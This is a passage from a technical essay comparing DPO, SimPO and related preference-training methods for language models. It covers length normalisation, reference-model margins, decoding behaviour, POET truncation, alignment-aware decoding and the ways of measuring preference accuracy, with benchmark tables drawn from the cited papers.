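where γ_ref = β [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]. This has the same form as SimPO's loss, but with sums in place of averages and a margin that varies from pair to pair. In the pair with 300 and 200 tokens, γ_ref is −2.15 at β = 0.05, which exactly offsets the longer response's initial disadvantage.

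The reference model only cancels that initial disadvantage, however. Suppose training raises the log probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. The 300-token response gains 15 and the 200-token one gains 10, so DPO's reward now favours the longer one, although the change per token was the same. Length-normalised DPO removes this effect by dividing each log ratio by the response's length:

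r(x, y) = (β / |y|) [log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Length-normalised DPO has the same loss as SimPO, except that it replaces the constant γ with β times the difference between the reference model's average log probabilities for the two responses.

Meng and colleagues tested this version of DPO in an appendix, along with a version that adds a constant margin to ordinary DPO. The next table combines these results with those of their SimPO ablations, which removed either the division by length or the margin. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

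| Method | Score | Margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Average | Constant | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | Average | None | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | Sum | Constant | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | Sum | From reference model | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with added margin | Sum | From reference model, plus a constant | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Length-normalised DPO | Average | From reference model | 21.0 | 21.7 |

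Without a reference model, dividing by length is clearly important. When this division is removed, SimPO's win rate drops by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, leaving it well below DPO's in both settings. Meng and colleagues report that the model then produces long, repetitive text. But on AlpacaEval 2, its answers were about 26% longer than standard SimPO's on Mistral-Base and about 6% shorter on Mistral-Instruct, so excess length can't be the whole reason for the lower win rate.

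A badly scaled β might be another reason. A β of 2 is hundreds of times as strong on a sum as on an average, and the published hyperparameter tables list no β for this ablation. CPO is a partial check, because it trains on sums without a reference model and Meng and colleagues tuned its β between 0.01 and 0.1. It scored 9.8% on Mistral-Base and 23.8% on Mistral-Instruct, below DPO both times, and on Mistral-Instruct its answers were 48% longer than SimPO's. These results support the case against sums but are not conclusive, because CPO's loss also includes a fine-tuning term that may have lowered its scores.

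Meng and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, as one would expect if DPO's reference model only partly corrects for length. Standard SimPO's correlation is close to that of the model before preference training, so averaging avoids strengthening the existing link between length and score but doesn't remove it. The correlations also don't predict how long a model's own answers will be. On Mistral-Base, DPO's answers were about a fifth shorter than SimPO's, despite DPO's higher correlation.

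Meng and colleagues also plotted the reward difference in each training pair against the difference in length. SimPO gave the preferred response a higher reward on average at every length difference. The model trained on summed log probability gave the preferred response a lower reward when it was the shorter one, and they conclude that this model learns such pairs poorly. But they measured both models' rewards by average log probability, which the second model wasn't trained on. Under the summed score, the shorter response starts with an advantage and may well score higher.

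If DPO's correction is only partial, dividing its log ratios by length should help. On Mistral-Base it does, raising the win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO. But on Mistral-Instruct the win rate falls from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the contrast to response lengths in the data. Preferred responses are markedly longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base pairs, but about the same length in the Mistral-Instruct pairs. That difference explains why normalisation might not help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowers the win rate by five points. An unsuitable β could be responsible, but the appendix gives no hyperparameters for these runs.

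Im and colleagues also combined length-normalised DPO with a penalty that keeps the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities near its original value. The combination beat DPO on all three of their models, scoring 25.0% against 21.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example. In separate runs, removing the penalty lowered the score by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. But those runs did not include ordinary DPO, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from dividing by length.

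### The reference model as a margin

Adding a constant margin to DPO brought no benefit in either setting. Meng and colleagues attribute this to γ_ref, the margin that the reference model already supplies for each pair, which they say makes a further one redundant. The formula makes this explanation plausible, but the results in the table don't consistently support it. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO differ only in where the margin comes from. They score almost the same on Mistral-Base, but on Mistral-Instruct SimPO is 10.4 points ahead, and it is 9.2 points ahead even with no margin. If those runs were equally well tuned, the reference model's margin lowered the score on Mistral-Instruct.

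γ_ref is high when the reference model already gives the preferred response much more probability than the other, and negative when it favours the wrong one. DPO therefore requires the largest gap on pairs the reference model already ranks correctly, while a small or even negative gap is enough on the rest. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) suggests the opposite, that the reference model may set smaller margins for easy examples and larger ones for hard ones. The formula contradicts this if an easy pair is one the reference model already ranks correctly.

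Çağatan and Akgün also measured the reference model's margins, before scaling by β, while training Pythia-1B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The margins stayed within a narrow range, which they take as a sign that a constant could replace them. But they plotted batch averages, which vary far less than the margins of individual pairs. The summaries were also short, and summed margins can be much larger for responses of several hundred tokens.

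### What makes the average a reward

DPO's reward follows from the RLHF objective. Meng and colleagues instead chose SimPO's reward because it resembles the scores used in decoding, and they list a more rigorous theoretical analysis as future work. One way to connect SimPO's reward to RLHF is to start from DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives the same probability to every possible response up to some maximum length. Then γ_ref is zero for every pair, and DPO's reward becomes β log π_θ(y | x) plus a constant.

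In the example where responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, switching to a uniform reference model changes the optimal probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The logarithms of the new probabilities are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, so they differ by exactly as much as the rewards do. Under a uniform reference model, the policy's log probabilities are a reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

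Çağatan and Akgün reach the same formula through maximum entropy reinforcement learning. This approach maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α H(π(· | x))

where the entropy H is the average of −log π(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, and α sets how much that counts. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α). Solving for the reward gives

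r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + α log Z(x)

and the term with Z(x) cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO. This is the uniform-reference argument in another form, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals a constant minus the entropy.

Both arguments justify the summed log probability, but neither justifies the average. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalisation and the margin are empirical additions that do not follow from their derivation. They therefore derive SimPO without its two distinctive features, and the ablation that removes only the division by length had the lowest score in the table. Dividing by length also breaks a step in the derivation. Çağatan and Akgün introduce it by replacing α with β/|y|, where |y| is the length of the response. The term α log Z(x) then becomes (β/|y|) log Z(x), which no longer cancels between responses of different lengths. Length-normalised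 DPO has the same problem.

A different uniform reference model, which chooses every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, does produce the average. Under this model, a response of |y| tokens has log probability −|y| log V. Length-normalised DPO divides this by |y|, which leaves −log V for every response, and that constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. SimPO with γ = 0 is therefore exactly length-normalised DPO with this reference model. The equivalence lends SimPO little support, because length-normalised DPO does not itself follow from the RLHF objective.

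DPO's reward measures changes from an ordinary reference model, which has already learned to write fluent text. SimPO gives up that starting point, because a uniform reference model contains no information about language. Everything that makes a response fluent has to come from the reward or be left over from the model's earlier training.

### Training without a reference model

RLHF's KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model when it has drifted away. An entropy bonus instead grows as a response becomes less probable, which can push the policy further from where it started. Çağatan and Akgün tested how much this matters in online training, where the policy generates new responses throughout and a separate reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus divided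 by length.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable with the KL penalty. With the entropy bonus, all three models soon over-optimised, exploiting the reward model's errors while their summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six bonus strengths. The bonus didn't seem to help even where training went well, since the smallest model reached a similar win rate without it. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the middle model's failure could be due to chance.

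These experiments don't test SimPO itself, which trains on a fixed set of pairs and never sends new text to a reward model. Çağatan and Akgün did test it, by training the smallest model with SimPO on the same kind of summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2, and the probabilities of the responses fell steeply. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, it performed much better. A low learning rate can evidently partly substitute for a reference model, at least on this small model and easy task.

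Meng and colleagues defend SimPO similarly, reporting that the KL divergence from the starting model stays reasonably small without any penalty. They credit the low learning rate, the variety of the training data and the robustness of large language models. They also found that a higher β reduces the divergence, perhaps partly because, with γ fixed, a higher β means a smaller target gap. But they measured the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set, whereas RLHF's penalty uses responses sampled from the policy. Their measurement could therefore miss large changes in the policy's own responses when these are unlike anything in the dataset. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates, though they did not see this happen with proper tuning.

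Their later results show how much performance can depend on that tuning. Before SimPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 78.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. After training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it solved 77.0%, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 44.6%. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate to 53.7% but cut the maths score to 57.4%. Gemma-2-9B, however, kept its maths score at every learning rate they tried.

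Im and colleagues independently measured how far SimPO moves a model, using the average change in log probability per token between the starting model and the trained one. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the change was −0.93 for SimPO and −0.30 for DPO at the same learning rate. Over a 300-token response, the summed log probability would fall by 280 for SimPO and 89 for DPO. On OLMo-7B, SimPO moved the model less than DPO did, with changes of −0.06 and −0.16. SimPO's best settings there used a lower learning rate than DPO's and a β of 0.3, a tenth of its best value on Mistral, and it barely improved the model's win rate. The SimPO loss therefore does not guarantee that a model stays close to its starting point, and whether it does depends on the model and the settings.

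Despite the large shift on Mistral, SimPO's length-controlled win rate there was 26.3%, compared with 23.7% for DPO and 18.2% before training. The 5% of tokens with the largest falls account for about half of the total shift. Im and colleagues argue that this concentration explains how a model can write better answers while the preferred responses in its training data become less probable.

Like DPO, SimPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' average log probabilities. Suppose a preferred and a dispreferred response both start with an average of −0.43. If training lowers them to −0.93 and −1.73, the gap of 0.80 meets the target that Meng and colleagues set for Mistral-Base, even though the probability of a typical token in the preferred response has fallen from 0.65 to 0.39. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and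 Iov (2026) call this "unlearning" and blame it for poor results with SimPO. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared each with its supervised fine-tuned starting point on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a smaller test that grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Arena-Hard before | After SimPO | After DPO | MT-Bench before | After SimPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
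| Llama3.2-3B | 7.5 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 4.56 | 4.22 | 4.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 5.40 | 5.72 | 5.30 |
| Gemma3-4B | 7.6 | 0.7 | 11.8 | 4.71 | 5.03 | 5.15 |

Gemma3-4B collapsed under SimPO but improved on MT-Bench, so it had not simply lost the ability to write. Afanasyev and Iov don't report how the probabilities of preferred responses changed, so the direct evidence for unlearning is missing. DPO's loss can also fall while the preferred response loses probability, yet DPO improved all three models on Arena-Hard. This suggests another cause, such as SimPO's lack of a reference model or poor settings. Poor settings are plausible because Afanasyev and Iov used the same hyperparameters for every model and don't report SimPO's β.

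Their remedy, also called SLIME, includes a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Removing this term lowered Gemma3-4B's score from 13.1 to 11.1 on Arena-Hard and from 6.15 to 5.21 on MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues had tried a similar addition to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, under a different test procedure from the one above, but cut the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

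## How training rewards relate to generation

Meng and colleagues chose the average log probability as SimPO's reward because they believe it is what guides a model when it generates text. Their argument against DPO's reward has four steps:

1. DPO trains on a log ratio between the policy and a reference model.
2. When the trained policy generates text, no reference model is present.
3. Generation approximately maximises the policy's average log probability.
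4. DPO therefore optimises a different quantity from the one that guides generation, and its responses may be worse as a result.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition, and Meng and colleagues present step 4 as a hypothesis. They support it by reporting that the wrong response has the higher average log probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO's reward ranks correctly. This result matters only if step 3 is true. Later papers repeat step 3 as a fact. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts preference training to mathematical reasoning, states it in nearly the same words, and Afanasyev and Iov call the average "the generation metric used during inference".

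### What decoding methods maximise

Meng and colleagues say that nobody can maximise the average log probability exactly. They also say that greedy decoding, beam search, nucleus sampling and top-k sampling (which draws from the k most probable tokens) all approximate the maximum, but this is wrong for most of these methods. Sampling doesn't maximise anything, and how often it produces a response depends on the sum of the token log probabilities, not their average. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and plain beam search looks for a high sum.

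Only length-normalised beam search ranks responses by their average log probability, and some versions do so only at the end. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes a version that runs an ordinary beam search on summed log probability, then reranks the candidates by the average.

Suppose response A has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 1, and response B has ten tokens, the first with probability 0.4 and the other nine with probability 1. A third response starts with a different token, which has probability 0.1. A has a summed log probability of −0.69 and an average of −0.35. B has a lower sum, −0.92, but a higher average, −0.09. The table shows how often each decoding method would produce A and B.

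| Decoding method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 56% | 44% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 60% | 38% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Beam search with two candidates, ranked by sum | 100% | 0% |
| Beam search with two candidates, ranked by average | 0% | 100% |

Every method except the last favors A. Lowering the temperature increases the disagreement with the average because it further favors the likelier first token, and B's nine certain tokens can't offset its less likely start.

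On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral-Base, 0.5 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 models. On Arena-Hard, they used greedy decoding. They did not use length-normalised beam search, so SimPO's published win rates come from decoding methods that do not maximise its reward.

It isn't clear what sampling according to the average would mean. Chen and colleagues make this point about length-normalised likelihoods in general, and *MARS* (2024), a paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, notes that such scores are not a probability distribution. In the example, converting the averages back from logarithms gives 0.71 for A and 0.91 for B, which already add up to more than one.

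Rescaling the scores to add up to one would produce a useless sampler. If one 305-token response is 10²⁰ times as probable as another under the policy, dividing their log probabilities by 305 shrinks this ratio to 1.16. A sampler based on the average would therefore produce the two almost equally often. Since nonsensical strings of 305 tokens vastly outnumber sensible ones, nearly all of its output would be nonsense.

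A decoder that found the highest-scoring text could still produce poor output. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared the likelihood of many responses with people's ratings of their quality. Likelihood was generally a good guide to quality, but the most likely texts tended to be repetitive or nonsensical, which the paper calls the likelihood trap. The paper measured the likelihood of whole sequences, but averaging over tokens would probably not help, because each repetition makes the next one more predictable.

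Step 3 is more plausible in a weaker form. Decoding methods favour tokens that are probable under the policy, and the summed and average log probabilities always rank two responses of the same length the same way. This supports a reward based on the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model, but gives no reason to divide by length. The summed log probability would match generation more closely, since it determines how often sampling produces a response. Yet when Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, its win rate fell below DPO's in both settings they tested. Unless β was badly scaled in that experiment, SimPO's performance does not come from matching generation more closely.

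Meng and colleagues also point out that researchers often use the average to rank the options in multiple-choice tests. There the average determines the answer, but the model isn't generating any text.

### Why DPO can sample from the policy alone

DPO is meant to generate text by sampling from the trained policy, not by maximising the log ratio. Its derivation builds the reference model into the optimal policy, so the trained policy already includes the reference model's contribution. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as fitting an implicit reward whose optimal policy is the policy being trained. If training succeeds, sampling from that policy maximises the RLHF objective.

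This is true even when the log ratio and the policy rank responses in opposite orders. The next table uses the reference probabilities and rewards from the earlier three-response example, but with β = 4 instead of 1. This makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model four times as large.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
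| Poor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.19 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Good | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The log ratio is highest for the good response, but the optimal policy still produces the poor one most often. The argument for SimPO is that this is a mismatch, although under the RLHF objective this policy is the best possible compromise between reward and KL penalty. It scores 0.78 on that objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference model. A policy that always gives the good response scores −4.44 because the penalty far outweighs the reward.

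However, this defence covers only sampling at temperature 1. Greedy decoding from the same policy would always return the poor response. If each response were a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 would cut the expected reward from 0.86 to 0.72. With β = 1, the good response is already the most probable, so a lower temperature raises the expected reward. We therefore can't tell from the derivation whether greedy decoding or low-temperature sampling, both common, will help or harm a DPO-trained model.

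The defence also relies on the penalty without justifying it. Someone who reads a single answer wants a good one and doesn't care how far the policy is from its reference model. The penalty is useful in training because the reward is unreliable on unfamiliar text, but that does not mean the ideal response is a random sample from the policy that maximises the penalised reward.

SimPO also has a mismatch between reward and generation. In the example with two and ten tokens, its reward is higher for B, but sampling from the policy produces A more often. No derivation shows that this mismatch is harmless, because the one by Çağatan and Akgün justifies the summed log probability but not the average.

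### What remains of the objection

The defence of DPO assumes that training reaches the optimum, but Chen and colleagues found that in practice it stops far short. The policy may therefore still assign a higher probability to the worse of two responses if the reference model strongly favoured it.

Suppose two responses have 300 tokens each, and the reference model gives the preferred one a summed log probability of −140 and the other −120. With β = 0.1, a true reward difference of 3 changes the log-probability gap by 30, so at the optimum the preferred response would lead by 10. If training stops halfway, at a reward difference of 1.5, the preferred response is still behind by 5, and sampling produces the dispreferred response about 150 times as often. DPO's loss on this pair is only 0.20, so further updates from it would be weak. SimPO's loss on the same policy would be 1.81 with the Mistral-Base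 settings of β = 2 and γ = 1.6, and its updates would stay strong until the preferred response was well ahead.

This is the best argument for a reward without a reference model. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, and even a large improvement may not change what the trained model writes. The argument doesn't depend on dividing by length, since both responses have 300 tokens.

Neither DPO's reward nor SimPO's controls the probability of responses outside the training pairs. DPO can move probability to a third response that nobody judged, as Im and colleagues illustrate. That response's log ratio also rises, so DPO's reward for it increases along with its probability, even though the response may be bad. SimPO has the same weakness, so basing the reward on the likelihood used in generation does not solve this problem.

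### Training on responses of equal length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe a different mismatch, which affects both DPO and SimPO. A model writes from left to right, so early mistakes can spoil everything after them. Early tokens are also the least certain, because the model has little context. Yet both rewards give every token in a response equal weight, so several hundred later tokens can outweigh the first few.

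Their remedy, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the other has 200, training uses only the first 200 tokens of each. The loss doesn't change, and there are no extra hyperparameters to tune. Because the cut-off varies from pair to pair, the model has to learn to separate good responses from bad ones at many lengths.

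The theory behind POET relies on a token-by-token reading of DPO from *From r to Q* (2024). Write s for the prompt and the text so far, a for the next token, and s′ for the text after adding it. For the optimal policy,

β log (π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where r(s, a) is any reward that the token earns directly and V(s) is the value of the text so far, meaning the reward that the optimal policy can expect from there on, after subtracting the KL penalty. If the reward comes only at the end of a response, the log ratio of an earlier token measures how much that token improves the prospects of the whole response.

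Adding this equation over the first k tokens cancels all the intermediate values. What remains is

reward so far + V(text after k tokens) = V(prompt) + β × (log ratio of the first k tokens)

V(prompt) is the same for both responses, so if the labels compared the left-hand side for two prefixes, DPO could train on the prefixes and keep the same optimal policy. Xiao and colleagues prove this, but no dataset contains such labels, because creating them would require knowing V. POET instead reuses the label from the complete responses for the truncated ones, on the assumption that it still holds.

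They tested this assumption by completing the truncated responses with a language model. They then used ArmoRM, the reward model from SimPO's later experiments, to check whether the completed response and the untouched shorter one kept their original order. The order held for 91.4% of UltraFeedback's own pairs, 93.8% of pairs of Llama-3-Instruct responses graded by PairRM, and 98.5% of similar pairs graded by ArmoRM. The last figure may be too high, because ArmoRM both graded and checked those pairs. In a separate test on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the difference in quality between preferred and dispreferred responses appeared early and then levelled off, which also suggests that the discarded text matters less.

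POET improved both methods on the two models with no previous preference training. The figures are win rates in percent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2. Xiao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so their scores are not comparable with those of Meng and colleagues.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | With POET | Arena-Hard | With POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
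| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 20.0 | 24.2 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3-Base, DPO | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 28.0 | 33.8 | 13.5 | 14.8 |

DPO gains much more from POET than SimPO does, and slightly overtakes it on Mistral-Base. The results on stronger starting models are less consistent. For Llama-3-Instruct trained with DPO on the ArmoRM-graded pairs, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The answers had become about a fifth shorter, which may have lowered the Arena-Hard score because that benchmark doesn't correct for length.

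The results don't establish that the emphasis on early tokens is responsible. When two responses have the same length, dividing by that length doesn't change which one scores higher. By making the lengths equal, POET turns DPO into length-normalised DPO with a β that varies from pair to pair, and removes any bias from the difference in length. In the example with two and ten tokens, cutting B to two tokens lowers its average from −0.09 to −0.46, so A's average of −0.35 is now higher, which agrees with sampling.

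An ablation on Mistral-Base suggests that equalising response lengths accounts for most of POET's improvement over DPO. Xiao and colleagues first kept only the first half of each response, which puts more emphasis on early tokens but leaves the lengths unequal. This raised DPO's win rate from 12.9% to 17.2%, well short of POET's 24.7%. SamPO, which reduces length bias by computing the reward on a random subset of tokens without favouring early ones, raised it to 22.4%, about four-fifths of POET's improvement. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight but doesn't equalise lengths, reached only 15.1%.

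The evidence that early tokens matter is stronger for SimPO, which already divides by length. SamPO did not improve SimPO's win rate (19.6%, against a baseline of 20.0%), whereas POET raised it to 24.2%. But keeping only the first half of each response lowered the win rate to 17.0%, and D²PO lowered it to 12.5%, so emphasising early tokens is evidently not enough by itself.

Safety training provides more direct support for the theory, because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses a harmful request. Xiao and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs whose preferred response was the safer one, then gave them harmful instructions from the AdvBench safety test. A classifier judged 45.2% of Mistral-Base's responses safe with ordinary DPO and 82.1% with POET. For Llama-3-Base, the share rose from 78.3% to 87.3%.

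POET raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate by 2.0 points on the ArmoRM-graded pairs but lowered it by 2.8 points on the PairRM-graded ones. Xiao and colleagues relate this to how often the preference labels still hold after truncation, which was 98.5% of the time for the ArmoRM-graded pairs and 93.8% for the PairRM-graded ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since POET helped most on UltraFeedback's own pairs, where only 91.4% of the labels held. Xiao and colleagues also found that the responses in the PairRM-graded pairs differed less in quality, with an average ArmoRM gap about a quarter as large as in the ArmoRM-graded pairs. Small differences may be easier to lose when the end of a response is missing. They warn against using POET where the end of a response determines its quality, as when the only error in a maths solution is the final answer.

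### Using the log ratio during generation

SimPO removes the reference model from training because generation does not use it. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves DPO's training unchanged and uses the reference model during generation.

Their starting point is that even a perfectly trained DPO policy inherits the reference model's biases. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the optimal policy and comparing two responses gives

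log (π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x)) = log (π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β

A better response is still less probable than a worse one if the reference model's preference for the worse one outweighs the reward difference divided by β. This is why the poor response is the most probable in the example with β = 4. The log ratio removes the reference model's preference, so the score depends only on the reward.

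No decoder can search all possible responses for the highest log ratio, so alignment-aware decoding builds a response greedily, one token at a time:

1. Run the DPO-trained policy and the reference model on the prompt and the text so far.
2. Discard every token whose probability under the trained policy is less than α times that of the most probable token.
3. For each remaining token, subtract its log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the trained policy.
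4. Append the token with the largest difference, and repeat until the response ends.

Berdoz and colleagues give an example with the prompt "What breed dog is smallest?" After "The smallest", greedy decoding continues with "breed", whereas alignment-aware decoding chooses "recognized", which leads to the more careful phrase "recognized breed of dog". The table below illustrates how this can happen with α = 0.1, using invented probabilities and two invented tokens in the last two rows.

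| Next token | Trained policy | Reference model | Log ratio | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breed | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | Yes |
| recognized | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | Yes |
| dog | 0.16 | 0.249 | −0.44 | Yes |
| extant | 0.04 | 0.001 | 3.69 | No |

Greedy decoding takes "breed", the most probable token. Alignment-aware decoding takes "recognized", because training has doubled its probability. "Extant" has a much higher log ratio, but its probability is below the cut-off of 0.05. Without the cut-off, the method usually produces degenerate text, because a tiny absolute change in a rare token's probability can produce a very large log ratio. The cut-off thus serves some of the same purpose as the KL penalty. Berdoz and colleagues found that α worked best between about 0.1 and 0.2, and used 0.1 in all their main experiments.

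Those experiments covered six preference datasets and four models (two Llama and two Qwen) with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. To simulate scarce data, the researchers trained each DPO model on only a tenth of the training pairs, adjusting a small set of added weights. They evaluated responses with a reward model that had access to much more data. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Across those combinations, its responses beat those from greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 60% to 99% of comparisons.

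Reward models can overrate text that a decoder has optimised so directly, so the other evaluations are more informative. Berdoz and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, two openly released models already trained with DPO on a large mixture of preference data. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding on 71.5% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for the 7B model and 75.2% for the 13B model. Similar tests on the models from the main experiments gave mostly similar results, but alignment-aware decoding won only 44% of comparisons with the smallest Qwen model trained on the Nectar dataset.

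They also asked 40 people to compare responses from one of the Llama models. People preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding in 58.7% of comparisons, a much smaller lead than under most of the automatic judges. The study had 502 comparisons across four rival decoding methods. If these were split equally, the 95% confidence interval for the 58.7% result would run from about 50% to 67%, so the advantage could be small. The preference for alignment-aware decoding over choosing the better of two samples was clearer, at 73.5% of comparisons.

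The gains seem to depend on using the right reference model. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced it with smaller Llama chat models, the average reward on the Argilla dataset dropped from 5.9 to 2.8 or less. This is good evidence that the log ratio between a DPO model and its own reference model contains information about preferences that greedy decoding doesn't fully use.

The benefit of alignment-aware decoding depends on how thoroughly DPO has changed the policy. When Berdoz and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the advantage shrank, and alignment-aware decoding won between 51% and 91% of comparisons with greedy decoding. Emulated fine-tuning, another method that combines both models' probabilities, had a higher average reward in three of the twelve cases. Results were also mixed for policies trained with reinforcement learning against a separate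 reward model. Berdoz and colleagues argue that such training doesn't preserve the relationship between log ratio and reward that their method needs.

Running two models for every token roughly halves the speed of generation on a single processor. To avoid this slowdown, Berdoz and colleagues used alignment-aware decoding to write new preferred responses, paired them with ordinary samples as dispreferred ones, and trained with DPO again. On one dataset, a model given only 10% of the original preference data performed nearly as well as one trained on all of it, without needing the reference model during generation. On UltraFeedback and Argilla, one round of this training also helped, but a second made the model worse under every decoding method they tried.

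## Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

A DPO-trained model can give one response in a pair the higher reward and the other the higher probability. A claim that it ranks 70% of preference pairs correctly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the responses were ranked by reward or by probability.

### Four accuracies for one model

Accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher than the other. Researchers use four different scores.

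| Measure | Score of a response | Method that uses this score as its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy by log ratio | The policy's summed log probability minus the reference model's | DPO |
| Reward accuracy by length-normalised log ratio | The same difference divided by the number of tokens | Length-normalised DPO |
| Summed ranking accuracy | The policy's summed log probability | CPO |
| Averaged ranking accuracy | The policy's average log probability | SimPO |

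For SimPO, reward accuracy is the same as averaged ranking accuracy. For DPO, it differs from ranking accuracy because only reward accuracy involves the reference model. β doesn't affect any of these accuracies, since multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. SimPO's margin γ doesn't affect them either, so a pair counts as correct even if the preferred response leads by less than γ.

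The next table shows the four scores for two invented pairs. In both, the preferred response has 20 tokens and the dispreferred one has 10.

| | Pair 1, preferred | Pair 1, dispreferred | Pair 2, preferred | Pair 2, dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's summed log probability | −24 | −10 | −16 | −10 |
| Reference model's summed log probability | −30 | −12 | −18 | −13 |
| Log ratio | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
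| Length-normalised log ratio | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Policy's average log probability | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Both log-ratio scores rank pair 1 correctly and pair 2 incorrectly. The average does the opposite, and the sum gets both pairs wrong. The same policy therefore has an accuracy of 0% under the sum and 50% under each of the other three scores. SimPO's score and DPO's give the same accuracy here even though they rank both pairs differently.

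The two log-ratio scores can also disagree. If the reference model gave the preferred response in pair 1 a sum of −27 instead of −30, that response's log ratio would be 3, still higher than the other response's 2. Its log ratio per token would be 0.15, lower than the other response's 0.2.

DPO's reward accuracy reflects only what training has changed, because every log ratio starts at zero. Ranking accuracy also includes what the reference model already got right or wrong.

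Publications don't always make clear which measure they use. The DPO code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) logs "dpo_pair_accuracy", which is reward accuracy computed from log ratios. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, write that their DPO training and evaluation use the same scoring function. But they evaluate with the policy's log probabilities alone, so their accuracies are ranking accuracies.

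Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample from the policy, not from the ratio of two models. This argument supports the summed version, but they also report the averaged one and don't recommend either for measuring a model's quality. Reward accuracy by log ratio is the more direct test of what DPO has learned from its pairs.

### Ranking accuracy in released models

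Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking accuracy for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, on 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets. Four of the models had already undergone preference training: Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. On most of the datasets, all four scored below or barely above 60%.

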